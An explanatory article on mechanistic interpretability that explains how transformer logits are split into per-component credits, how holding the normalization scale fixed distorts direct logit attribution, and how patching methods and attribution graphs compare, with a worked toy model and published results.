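# Additive credit assignment over transformer components, and when it misleads

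## How a transformer's output is written as a sum of component contributions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token fits next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, often want to know how much each part of the network contributed to a particular logit. A standard method is additive credit assignment, in which they write the logit as a sum with one term for each part and interpret each term as that part's contribution. For example, they might find that one part added 1.2 to the logit for "Paris" and another subtracted 0.3.

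Dividing credit into a sum over parts makes sense because a transformer builds its final internal state by adding vectors, so the sum follows the actual computation quite closely. The terms are harder to interpret, because the model doesn't determine what to hold fixed when crediting one part, or what to compare that part with.

### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of the computation that most later work uses. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. Every layer then makes two additions. The attention heads go first, and they carry information between positions: a head gives each position up to the current one a weight, averages what it finds there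 by those weights, and adds the result, after a linear map, to the stream at the current position. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network) follows. It works on one position at a time, passes the vector there through a nonlinear function and adds what comes out. If $z^l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ the joint output of that layer's heads and $m^l$ the output of its MLP layer, then

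$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

No layer overwrites the stream. The only way for a later layer to delete something is to add its negative.

Each layer's attention term is an exact sum over its heads. Textbook accounts obscure this by stacking the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and get the same answer by multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the resulting vectors. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its final vector at any position is the embedding plus 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and a few constant bias vectors. From here on, a component is any part of a transformer that adds its own vector to the residual stream.

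Adding the contributions is the only linear step. Each component takes its input from the stream after earlier components have added to it, so a change to one head in layer 5 can change the vector that every component in layers 6 to 11 adds.

### From the stream to a logit

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and takes its dot product with one learned vector per vocabulary token. These vectors make up the unembedding matrix. The dot product with token $y$'s vector, $u_y$, is the logit of $y$. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

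Two kinds of normalization are common. The older one, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the $d$ entries:

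$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\rho(x)}, \qquad \rho(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesizing that LayerNorm works because it rescales its input and that centering does little. When the input's entries already average zero, the two methods perform the same core operation. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

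Both formulas divide the whole vector by a single number, the normalization scale, and that number depends on all components together. Let $c_i$ be the vector that component $i$ adds (counting the embedding as a component), so that the final stream is $x = \sum_i c_i$. Under RMSNorm the logit of token $y$ is then

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) = \frac{1}{\rho(x)} \sum_i w_y \cdot c_i, \qquad w_y = \gamma \odot u_y.$$

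The vector $w_y$ is the readout direction for $y$. LayerNorm gives nearly the same expression. Subtracting the mean is linear, so we can apply it to each component separately, and the bias adds a constant, $\beta \cdot u_y$, that belongs to no component. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis, reasoning that it folds into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", which is the $1/\rho(x)$ in front of the sum.

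### Direct logit attribution

The formula suggests an obvious way to hand out credit. Take the scale that the model actually produced on this prompt, treat it as a constant, and give each component its own term:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_i(y) = \frac{w_y \cdot c_i}{\rho(x)}.$$

This method is called direct logit attribution, and its credits add up exactly to the logit (under LayerNorm, once the constant is included). Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe it as an extension of the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the network to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. They also divide each head's credit among the source tokens, which can be done exactly because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", this let them separate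 heads that draw mainly on the subject (the Colosseum), heads that draw mainly on the relation (country of), and mixed heads that draw on both.

Researchers usually apply the method to a difference between two logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a component that raises every logit by 2 gets a credit of 2 for "Paris" without making "Paris" any more likely. Subtracting the logit of a rival token removes the shared amount, and the sum keeps its form with $\gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$ as the readout direction. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary also works. The choice affects what the credits measure. When the comparison is a rival answer, a component that raises both answers' logits equally gets zero credit.

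Papers from 2026 routinely use direct logit attribution, but they treat the normalization scale slightly differently. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, and fixed the scale at its forward-pass value. When training had introduced the two tasks unevenly, the credits showed that the second attention layer contributed mostly to one task and the second MLP layer mostly to the other. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model not to say a word can fail, also fixes the scale at this value. It finds that the late MLP layers all raise the forbidden word's logit, while attention lowers it in the last few layers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) omits the normalization. The next section covers how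 much error a fixed scale introduces.

### Indirect object identification

Much of the early evidence about these methods comes from one task, indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model has to predict whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They scored it by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The score averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Chughtai and colleagues later objected that this score covers only half of the problem, because it measures which of the two names the model prefers but not whether the model predicts a name at all.

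Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads (28 in the published version). Those closest to the output are the name-mover heads, chiefly 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). At the last position, these heads attend to the earlier "Mary" and copy it toward the output. To test the copying, the researchers fed each head the stream at a name's position and checked whether that name was among the top five output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, push the output away from the name they attend to. The task remains a standard test case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for signs of GPT-2 small's errors on it.

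### Direct and total effects

Direct logit attribution is computed from a single run of the model, without changing any of its activations. Ablation is an intervention that replaces a component's output with a baseline value to see how the prediction changes. The baseline may be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. The choice of baseline is important and is discussed in "Choosing what a component is compared with".

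What happens after the replacement depends on how much of the network may respond. Suppose the intervention touches only the final residual stream. The researcher lets the model run as usual, subtracts $c_i$ at the very end, and normalizes what remains. The direct effect of component $i$ is the resulting change:

$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{w_y \cdot x}{\rho(x)} - \frac{w_y \cdot (x - c_i)}{\rho(x - c_i)}.$$

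With a nonzero baseline, one replaces $c_i$ with the baseline vector, as *Successor Heads* (2023) describes. Later components keep their original outputs, but the normalization scale is recomputed, which is why the direct effect differs from direct logit attribution.

The total effect comes from altering the component where it sits and letting everything after it respond. Later heads may attend elsewhere, later MLP layers may add different vectors, and the scale changes as well. If $b_i$ is the baseline,

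$$\mathrm{TE}_i = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y \mid c_i \text{ replaced by } b_i,\ \text{later components recomputed}).$$

Both formulas subtract the altered run from the ordinary one, so a positive number means that the component was helping.

Papers define "direct" effects differently, so their numbers may not be comparable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) keep the scale at its original value, so their direct effect equals direct logit attribution, up to sign, when the baseline is zero. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects by path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that avoid other attention heads. Those paths include later MLP layers, so a name mover's "direct" effect in their sense includes what those layers did with its output.

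McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect with the total effect of removing it, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. The two measures correlated poorly in most layers. For most layers and prompts the direct effect was larger, partly because later layers compensated for the loss. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a component also damages whatever depends on it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports a milder mismatch for multiple-choice questions. Of the 45 components with the highest direct effect, the top two had much lower total effects, while one head in layer 24 had a total effect far above its direct one. That head worked mostly through later heads that pick out the letter of the right answer.

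### Patching, exact and approximate

Activation patching is the most common way to measure a total effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting activations in one run with activations stored from a run on another input, and lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction moves toward "Paris", that activation carried enough information to produce the change. If the prediction doesn't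 move, the usual interpretation is that the information was elsewhere.

Each activation needs a run of its own, which adds up. A 4-billion-parameter model may have more than a thousand heads, and a study may use hundreds of prompts. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each number inside the model changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the two side by side. Let $M$ be the score of interest as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the value to swap in and the value already there. Then

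$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \quad \text{(activation patching)}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta \quad \text{(attribution patching)}.$$

According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. But $\hat{\Delta}$ is a linear extrapolation from the starting point, so it is inaccurate where the model's response is nonlinear. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinearity downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the component does little to predict the error. On GPT-2, however, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error to four components, which favours the common practice of screening every component with gradients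 and then patching a short list exactly.

### An exact sum and a causal question

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a paper of November 2026, used both kinds of method on the same behaviour, and it shows well how they differ. The models, three of them with 3 to 4 billion parameters, read a list of sentences with made-up labels, say "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, and then had to label a new sentence. The score was the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (natural-log units; 2 nats means that the model favours the right label about sevenfold). For single-token labels this equals the difference of the two logits, and Gao and Gao write it as

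$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l\Big),$$

with $e$ for the embedding, $a_i$ for the heads, $m_l$ for the MLP layers, $\rho$ for the root mean square of the final stream, and $w$ for the readout direction of the difference. Computed from the recorded components of Qwen3-4B, the right-hand side matched the model's own margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

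On prompts with twelve labelled examples, the margin averaged +0.68 nats. Of this, attention in the last six layers was assigned +0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 +0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11. Gao and Gao then flipped the class so that the other label became correct, and measured how much each head's direct term contributed to the change in the margin. Fourteen of Qwen's 1,152 heads accounted for half of the change, and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3, another of the three models, eight heads accounted for half and 45 for 80%.

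The heads in layers 21 to 29 receive little direct credit, but interventions show that they have a much larger effect. Gao and Gao patched the outputs of twenty "reader" heads, which look up the matching labels, from a class-flipped prompt into the ordinary run. On a related set of prompts, this produced 1.08 of the 1.80 nats by which the full flip moved the margin. Only about a third of that effect reached the logits directly. The rest passed through later heads and MLP layers, which received the direct credit because they wrote it into the final stream. As Gao and Gao put it, the direct accounting "credits each nat to the last component that wrote it", whereas patching credits the source. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that an early head's direct score can even have the wrong sign when a later head cancels its output.

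Gao and Gao also used the direct credits from the sum to predict that knocking out the seven largest direct writers in the late layers would cause a loss of 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured loss was 0.16 nats, with an interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24, and they count this as weak support.

A sum can be arithmetically exact without answering a causal question. Direct logit attribution measures how much each vector in the final stream's sum pointed along the readout direction in one run. It doesn't show what the logit would have been if a head had done something else. Nor is the sum's exactness evidence that the credits are right. Adding a vector to one component's output and subtracting it from another's leaves the total unchanged, so it still matches the model's logit just as well, but this can change those two components' credits by any amount. Gao and Gao call their decomposition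 an accounting identity for this reason, and they test whether the heads they named are enough by replacing the outputs of the others.

### A toy model

Real models are too large to show by hand where the different credits come apart, so the sections that follow return to a model with two components. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers come from no trained network. The residual stream has two dimensions and one position. Component A writes the vector $(3, 0)$ and component B writes $(0, 4)$. There is no embedding, no learned gain, and no component after these two. For the normalization the model divides the stream by its length, which for a vector of two entries differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The readout direction for the token of interest is $(1, 0)$. The stream is then $(3, 4)$, its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and the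 logit is

$$\frac{(1, 0) \cdot (3, 4)}{5} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

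## Holding the normalization scale fixed

Direct logit attribution holds the toy model's length fixed at 5 and divides each component's term by it. A writes $(3, 0)$ and gets $3/5 = 0.6$, while B writes $(0, 4)$ and gets $0/5 = 0$. The credits add up to the logit of 0.6, and B appears to have contributed nothing.

But most of the 5 came from B. If we remove B and let the model normalize what is left, the stream is $(3, 0)$, its length is 3, and the logit rises to $3/3 = 1$. Removing A instead leaves $(0, 4)$ and a logit of 0. The direct effects are therefore

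$$\mathrm{DE}_A = 0.6 - 0 = 0.6, \qquad \mathrm{DE}_B = 0.6 - 1 = -0.4.$$

They sum to 0.2, not 0.6. No component comes after A and B, so none could have responded to the removal, and the whole difference comes from the divisor.

Direct logit attribution can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a component whose removal wouldn't change the logit. Suppose a third component wrote $(3, 4)$, a copy of the existing stream. The stream would become $(6, 8)$ and its length would double to 10, so the logit would still be 0.6. Direct logit attribution would give the new component $3/10 = 0.3$, half of the logit.

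### The size of the error

A short calculation gives the error for any component. Subtracting the fixed-scale credit from the direct effect leaves

$$\mathrm{DE}_i - \mathrm{DLA}_i = \frac{w_y \cdot (x - c_i)}{\rho(x)} - \frac{w_y \cdot (x - c_i)}{\rho(x - c_i)} = \big(\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{DLA}_i\big)\left(1 - \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho(x - c_i)}\right).$$

The product's left factor is the part of the logit that direct logit attribution assigns to all the other components. The right factor depends on how much the scale changes when component $i$ is removed. For B the product is $0.6 \times (1 - 5/3) = -0.4$. For A it is zero, even though removing A shrinks the length from 5 to 4, because B supplies none of the logit.

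The error depends on the rest of the logit, so it can be large compared with a component's own credit. If a head's vector is a tenth as long as the final stream and perpendicular to everything else in it, removing the head lowers the scale by about 0.5%. For a logit of 4, the error is then about −0.02. This hardly matters for a head with a credit of 0.4, but a head with a credit of 0.02 would have a direct effect of almost zero. If the rest of the logit is positive, a component that points against the rest of the stream has an error of the opposite sign, because removing it makes the stream longer.

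After an ablation, the same rescaling enlarges the remaining components' terms. This is one cause of the self-repair covered in "Components that erase, oppose or replace one another".

### Why gradients give credits that sum to zero

Normalization also affects what a gradient can measure. Let $f(x) = w_y \cdot x / \rho(x)$ be the logit, leaving out the tiny constant $\epsilon$. If we multiply the whole stream by a positive number $k$, the numerator and the scale both grow by the factor $k$, so $f(kx) = f(x)$. Every component could write twice as much and no logit would move. Differentiating with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives

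$$\nabla f(x) \cdot x = \sum_i \nabla f(x) \cdot c_i = 0.$$

The terms of this sum are the credits from a common method called gradient times input, which multiplies each component's vector by the gradient of the output. They always sum to zero here, however large the logit is. (A bias that the model adds after the division is a constant and doesn't change the result.)

In the toy model, the gradient at $(3, 4)$ is $(0.128, -0.096)$. Multiplying it by each vector gives $3 \times 0.128 = 0.384$ for A and $4 \times (-0.096) = -0.384$ for B.

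These credits are closely related to the fixed-scale ones. Writing out the gradient gives

$$\nabla f(x) \cdot c_i = \mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{logit}(y)\,\frac{x \cdot c_i}{x \cdot x}.$$

The fraction is component $i$'s share of the stream's squared length, which is $9/25$ for A and $16/25$ for B. These shares add up to 1, so together the gradient credits subtract the entire logit. Fixing the scale removes this subtraction. Researchers can do this in code by treating $\rho$ as a constant when they compute the gradient, and gradient times input then equals the direct logit attribution.

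| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale (direct logit attribution) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Removal with the scale recomputed (direct effect) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but the rows measure different things. The fixed-scale row divides the numerator of one run among the components. The direct effects measure what would change if a component's vector were missing from the final stream. The gradient row takes the effect of a small proportional change in that vector and extrapolates it to the vector's full size.

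Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured how much of the readout direction lies along the residual stream in VideoMamba, a trained video classifier. VideoMamba is a state-space model, not a transformer, and passes information between positions through a recurrent state instead of attention. But each block still adds a vector to a residual stream, and the classifier reads that stream through a normalization without a bias, so the algebra above applies. Only the part of the readout direction perpendicular to the stream appears in the gradient. The part along the stream was 32 to 44% as long as the whole readout direction over the range of logits they observed, compared with 60% in the toy model. Because of that part, a vector that only lengthens the stream receives credit for a logit that it doesn't change.

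Switching to the gradient at the final stream wasn't enough to fix the problem. A gradient is accurate for small changes, but the median block moved VideoMamba's stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. Credits from the final gradient added up to only 24 to 35% of the fixed-scale total. Their sum isn't zero because it includes the blocks but not the embedding. Trędowicz and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over each block's step, a method related to integrated gradients (see "What the Shapley and integrated-gradients axioms guarantee").

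They then tested whether the choice matters for explanations by ranking regions of a video by credit, restoring or removing the top-ranked regions first, and measuring how strongly the prediction responded. On Kinetics-400, a standard set of action clips, the score for ranking regions across both space and time was 0.414 with the plain readout direction, 0.439 with the final gradient and 0.452 with the averaged gradient. The averaged gradient beat the plain direction in five of six comparisons over two datasets. The exception was the ranking of whole frames on the other dataset, at 0.154 against 0.156. The gains are modest for a correction that concerns a third or more of the readout direction. They were also measured on patches of video, so they don't show how much a ranking of attention heads in a language model would improve.

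### What the shared divisor leaves intact

All fixed-scale credits at one position in one run have the same divisor. If the toy model divided by 50 instead of 5, every credit would be ten times smaller, but their order and ratios would stay the same. So a claim such as "this head wrote twice as much along the readout direction as that one" doesn't depend on the scale.

The ranking still follows the fixed-scale credits. B ranks last, with a credit of zero for any divisor, even though its direct effect of −0.4 is two thirds the size of A's.

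Comparisons across prompts depend on the scale. Suppose that on a second prompt A writes the same $(3, 0)$ but B writes nothing. A's credit rises from 0.6 to 1, and a researcher comparing the two prompts might wrongly conclude that A had become more active. Averages over a dataset have a similar problem, because a prompt whose final stream has a small norm gets more weight than one whose final stream has a large norm. Reporting the undivided product $w_y \cdot c_i$ together with the scale would show which of the two had changed.

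Logit differences have the same problem, because the scale multiplies them just as it multiplies the logits. If the toy model has a rival token with the readout direction $(-1, 0)$, the rival's logit is −0.6 and the difference is 1.2. B's fixed-scale credit for the difference is zero, but without B the difference would be 2. If these two tokens were the whole vocabulary, the model would give the first one a probability of 77% with B and 88% without it. B makes the model less confident, and direct logit attribution can't capture this, whichever pair of tokens the researcher compares. By the error formula, the problem goes away only if the other components leave the two tokens tied, or if the removal doesn't change the scale.

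### Measuring the error in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in a language model. They ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection. For every attention head they computed both the direct logit attribution and the direct effect on the logit of the token that actually came next. They then divided the average absolute gap between the two by the average absolute direct effect:

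$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|} \times 100\%.$$

The result was 49.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. With the scale fixed, the estimated direct effect is therefore off by about half the size of a typical direct effect.

The 49% gap is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't mean that each head's credit is off by half. The error formula suggests that the relative error is largest for heads with small credits, which would leave the best-known heads fairly little affected, but the published figure isn't broken down by head. The figure is also for single logits, so it includes changes that move all logits equally, which have no effect on the softmax output. The gap for logit differences could therefore be larger or smaller.

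Baroni and colleagues mainly aimed to eliminate the problem by removing the normalization. Stefan Heimersheim had already done this for GPT-2 small in a workshop paper, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). They extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Their method keeps the linear steps of LayerNorm and replaces only the standard deviation with a constant, its average over the tokens in a batch. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model beyond repair, so they replaced one normalization at a time and fine-tuned the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for some steps before the next. They started with the normalizations that feed the MLP layers, then replaced those that feed the attention heads, and finally the one before the unembedding.

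The training loss usually jumped after a replacement and then settled. A penalty for differences in standard deviation between token positions was added to make training more stable. The larger models needed the penalty, but GPT-2 small didn't.

The table shows how much removing LayerNorm increased cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Each figure is the increase over the best model with LayerNorm. On OpenWebText, that model was a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its LayerNorm intact, and on the filtered Pile it was the original GPT-2.

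| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Extra loss, OpenWebText | Extra loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on geometric average, and an increase of 0.096 means about 9% less. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the changed GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on very few sequences. Its median loss was close to normal, at 1.09 against 1.01.

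In the changed GPT-2 small, the gap between direct logit attribution and direct effect was necessarily 0.00%, because a constant divisor makes $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(x - c_i)$ equal and the error formula then gives zero. The fine-tuned copy that kept LayerNorm had a gap of 57.85%, so fine-tuning by itself did not reduce the gap.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Many researchers had also expected that holding the scale fixed would improve attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the total effect of a replacement. The zero-sum result shows that this gradient does not capture changes along the stream's own direction. Neel Nanda, who introduced the method, had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

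Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the indirect object identification task. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly, and compared its estimates with exact activation patching in the original GPT-2 small, the fine-tuned copy with LayerNorm, and the copy without it. The results were very similar across the three models. Relative to the fine-tuned copy, the average improvement per layer from removing LayerNorm was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so if anything the estimates got slightly worse.

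The two results are consistent. A direct effect involves only the final stream, where normalization is the only nonlinear step between a component and the logits. A total effect also passes through the attention softmax and the MLP layers that follow, and those nonlinearities were evidently enough to make the estimate inaccurate even without LayerNorm. This agrees with Zhang and Wang's finding that most of the error in attribution patching comes from downstream of the patched component. Recomputing or removing the scale therefore makes direct effects exact but does little to improve estimates of total effects, which are harder to obtain.

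### Confidence neurons

Trained language models contain parts that behave much like component B. An MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, so the algebra for components also applies to single neurons. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have unusually large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. Researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons.

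Some neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. Their output hardly favours one token over another, so direct logit attribution on a logit difference gives them nearly zero. But the output vector is long, so it increases the final normalization scale, and dividing by that larger scale shrinks all the differences between logits. The ranking of the tokens stays roughly the same while the probabilities become more even. This can make a model's predictions less confident when the context leaves the next token uncertain.

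Removing LayerNorm tests this account. If the neurons work through the scale, they should stop working once the scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 medium, in the fine-tuned copy and in the model without LayerNorm. They ablated each neuron by replacing its activation with its average over the dataset. This changed the loss noticeably for all three neurons in the original model, but not at all in the model without LayerNorm.

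The neurons are in the last MLP layer, so no later head or MLP layer could have carried their effect to the logits. The effect had to get there either directly or through the final normalization, and its disappearance suggests the latter. But the effect was already much weaker in the copy that had only been fine-tuned, which Baroni and colleagues suspected was due to their fine-tuning settings. Some of the drop therefore has nothing to do with LayerNorm, though the effect fell to zero only when LayerNorm was removed.

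This omission is serious because researchers use the method to find which parts of a model matter. A neuron can change the model's confidence in every answer, and ablating it can measurably worsen the model's predictions, even though its fixed-scale credit for any particular answer stays near zero.

### A model without LayerNorm is a different model

Credits are exact in the versions without LayerNorm, but they describe the changed network rather than the original. The clearest example is the confidence neurons, which do nothing in the version of GPT-2 medium without LayerNorm. An exact analysis of that version would therefore miss their function in the original model.

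Baroni and colleagues also found that in the original GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token position grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, close to ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that place at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The researchers doubted that the loss of the confidence neurons explained all of this, and they advised caution in using models without LayerNorm as stand-ins for the originals.

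Baroni and colleagues also narrowed their conclusion. In the 2025 paper, they inferred that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models can perform comparably without the layers at inference. Their conference slides list removing LayerNorm from models larger than GPT-2 XL as an open question, and the models people now use are far larger than that.

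Removing every normalization except the final one wouldn't solve the problem either, because that is the one direct logit attribution has to hold fixed. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a way to phase normalization out with a single schedule for the whole network, instead of layer by layer. By default, the method keeps the final normalization to anchor the overall scale. The paper also shows that an additional loss term can provide the anchor instead, so the final normalization can be removed too.

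### The case for fixing the scale

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) states the usual justification for the practice. Treating the standard deviation as a constant turns LayerNorm into a linear function "without changing the computational result", since the constant is the value the model actually used. The paper does this throughout a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, to trace its outputs back to features in earlier layers. Such tracing also has to fix the scales inside the network, and some versions fix the attention patterns as well ("Attribution graphs, which also hold attention patterns fixed").

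The totals can be very accurate. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that uses RMSNorm. The prompt is "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", and the score is the logit of "verify" minus the logit of "assume". With the scale held fixed, the credits of the embedding and every layer added up to 0.04 logits more than the model's actual margin of 4.31, an error of about 1%.

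This is good evidence that the researchers recorded the vectors correctly and applied the right readout direction, but not that the scale is unimportant. With the observed scale as the divisor, the credits must add up to the margin, apart from numerical error, regardless of what would happen if a component were removed. In the toy model they add up exactly, $0.6 + 0 = 0.6$, yet B's credit is 0.4 away from its direct effect. No other way of dividing up the 0.6 could match every direct effect, because the true direct effects add up to 0.2.

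The same example also shows that large contributions can cancel to give a small total. Direct logit attribution gave the final layer of Qwen3.5-2B a credit of 0.7 logits. He, Shen and colleagues divided that credit further, among directions in the unembedding matrix that correspond to groups of related words. Directions for verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits, but directions for "assume", related verbs and other things cancelled most of this. An error of only 0.04 in the total can therefore coexist with much larger errors in the parts, as long as those errors offset one another.

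A better defence is that many components write vectors that are short compared with the final stream. Removing one of them barely changes the scale, and if it also has a large credit, the fixed-scale figure will be close to its direct effect. This is plausible for a head that writes strongly and specifically toward one answer, but it is a claim about particular components. Researchers can check it without running the model again, because the first run already recorded the final stream and the component's vector. Computing the direct effect then takes one subtraction and one more normalization. Fixing the scale did no harm for that component on that prompt if the two figures agree, but a difference, as with B, means that the component acts partly by rescaling the other components' contributions.

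## Attribution graphs, which also hold attention patterns fixed

Direct logit attribution credits whichever component last wrote to the final stream. To trace the credit further back, a researcher must divide that component's input in the same way, then the inputs of earlier components, and so on back to the prompt. But most of these steps aren't sums, because MLP layers are nonlinear and an attention head uses the stream both to supply the content it copies and to set the weights for copying it.

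Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's way around this in *Circuit Tracing*. They rewrite the model for one prompt at a time so that the steps between its parts become sums, then draw the result as an attribution graph. They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### Building the graph

The first step is to train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of many features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and is active only if what it reads exceeds a threshold. An active feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the output of its own layer and to those of later layers. If $r^l$ is the stream that the MLP layer reads at layer $l$, the feature activations $f^l$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat m^l$ are

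$$f^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^l\, r^l\big), \qquad \hat m^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l' \to l} f^{l'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at once. People can often tell from example texts what a feature responds to. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

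If the reconstructions simply replace the MLP outputs, their errors build up from layer to layer. With this substitution, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average text because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

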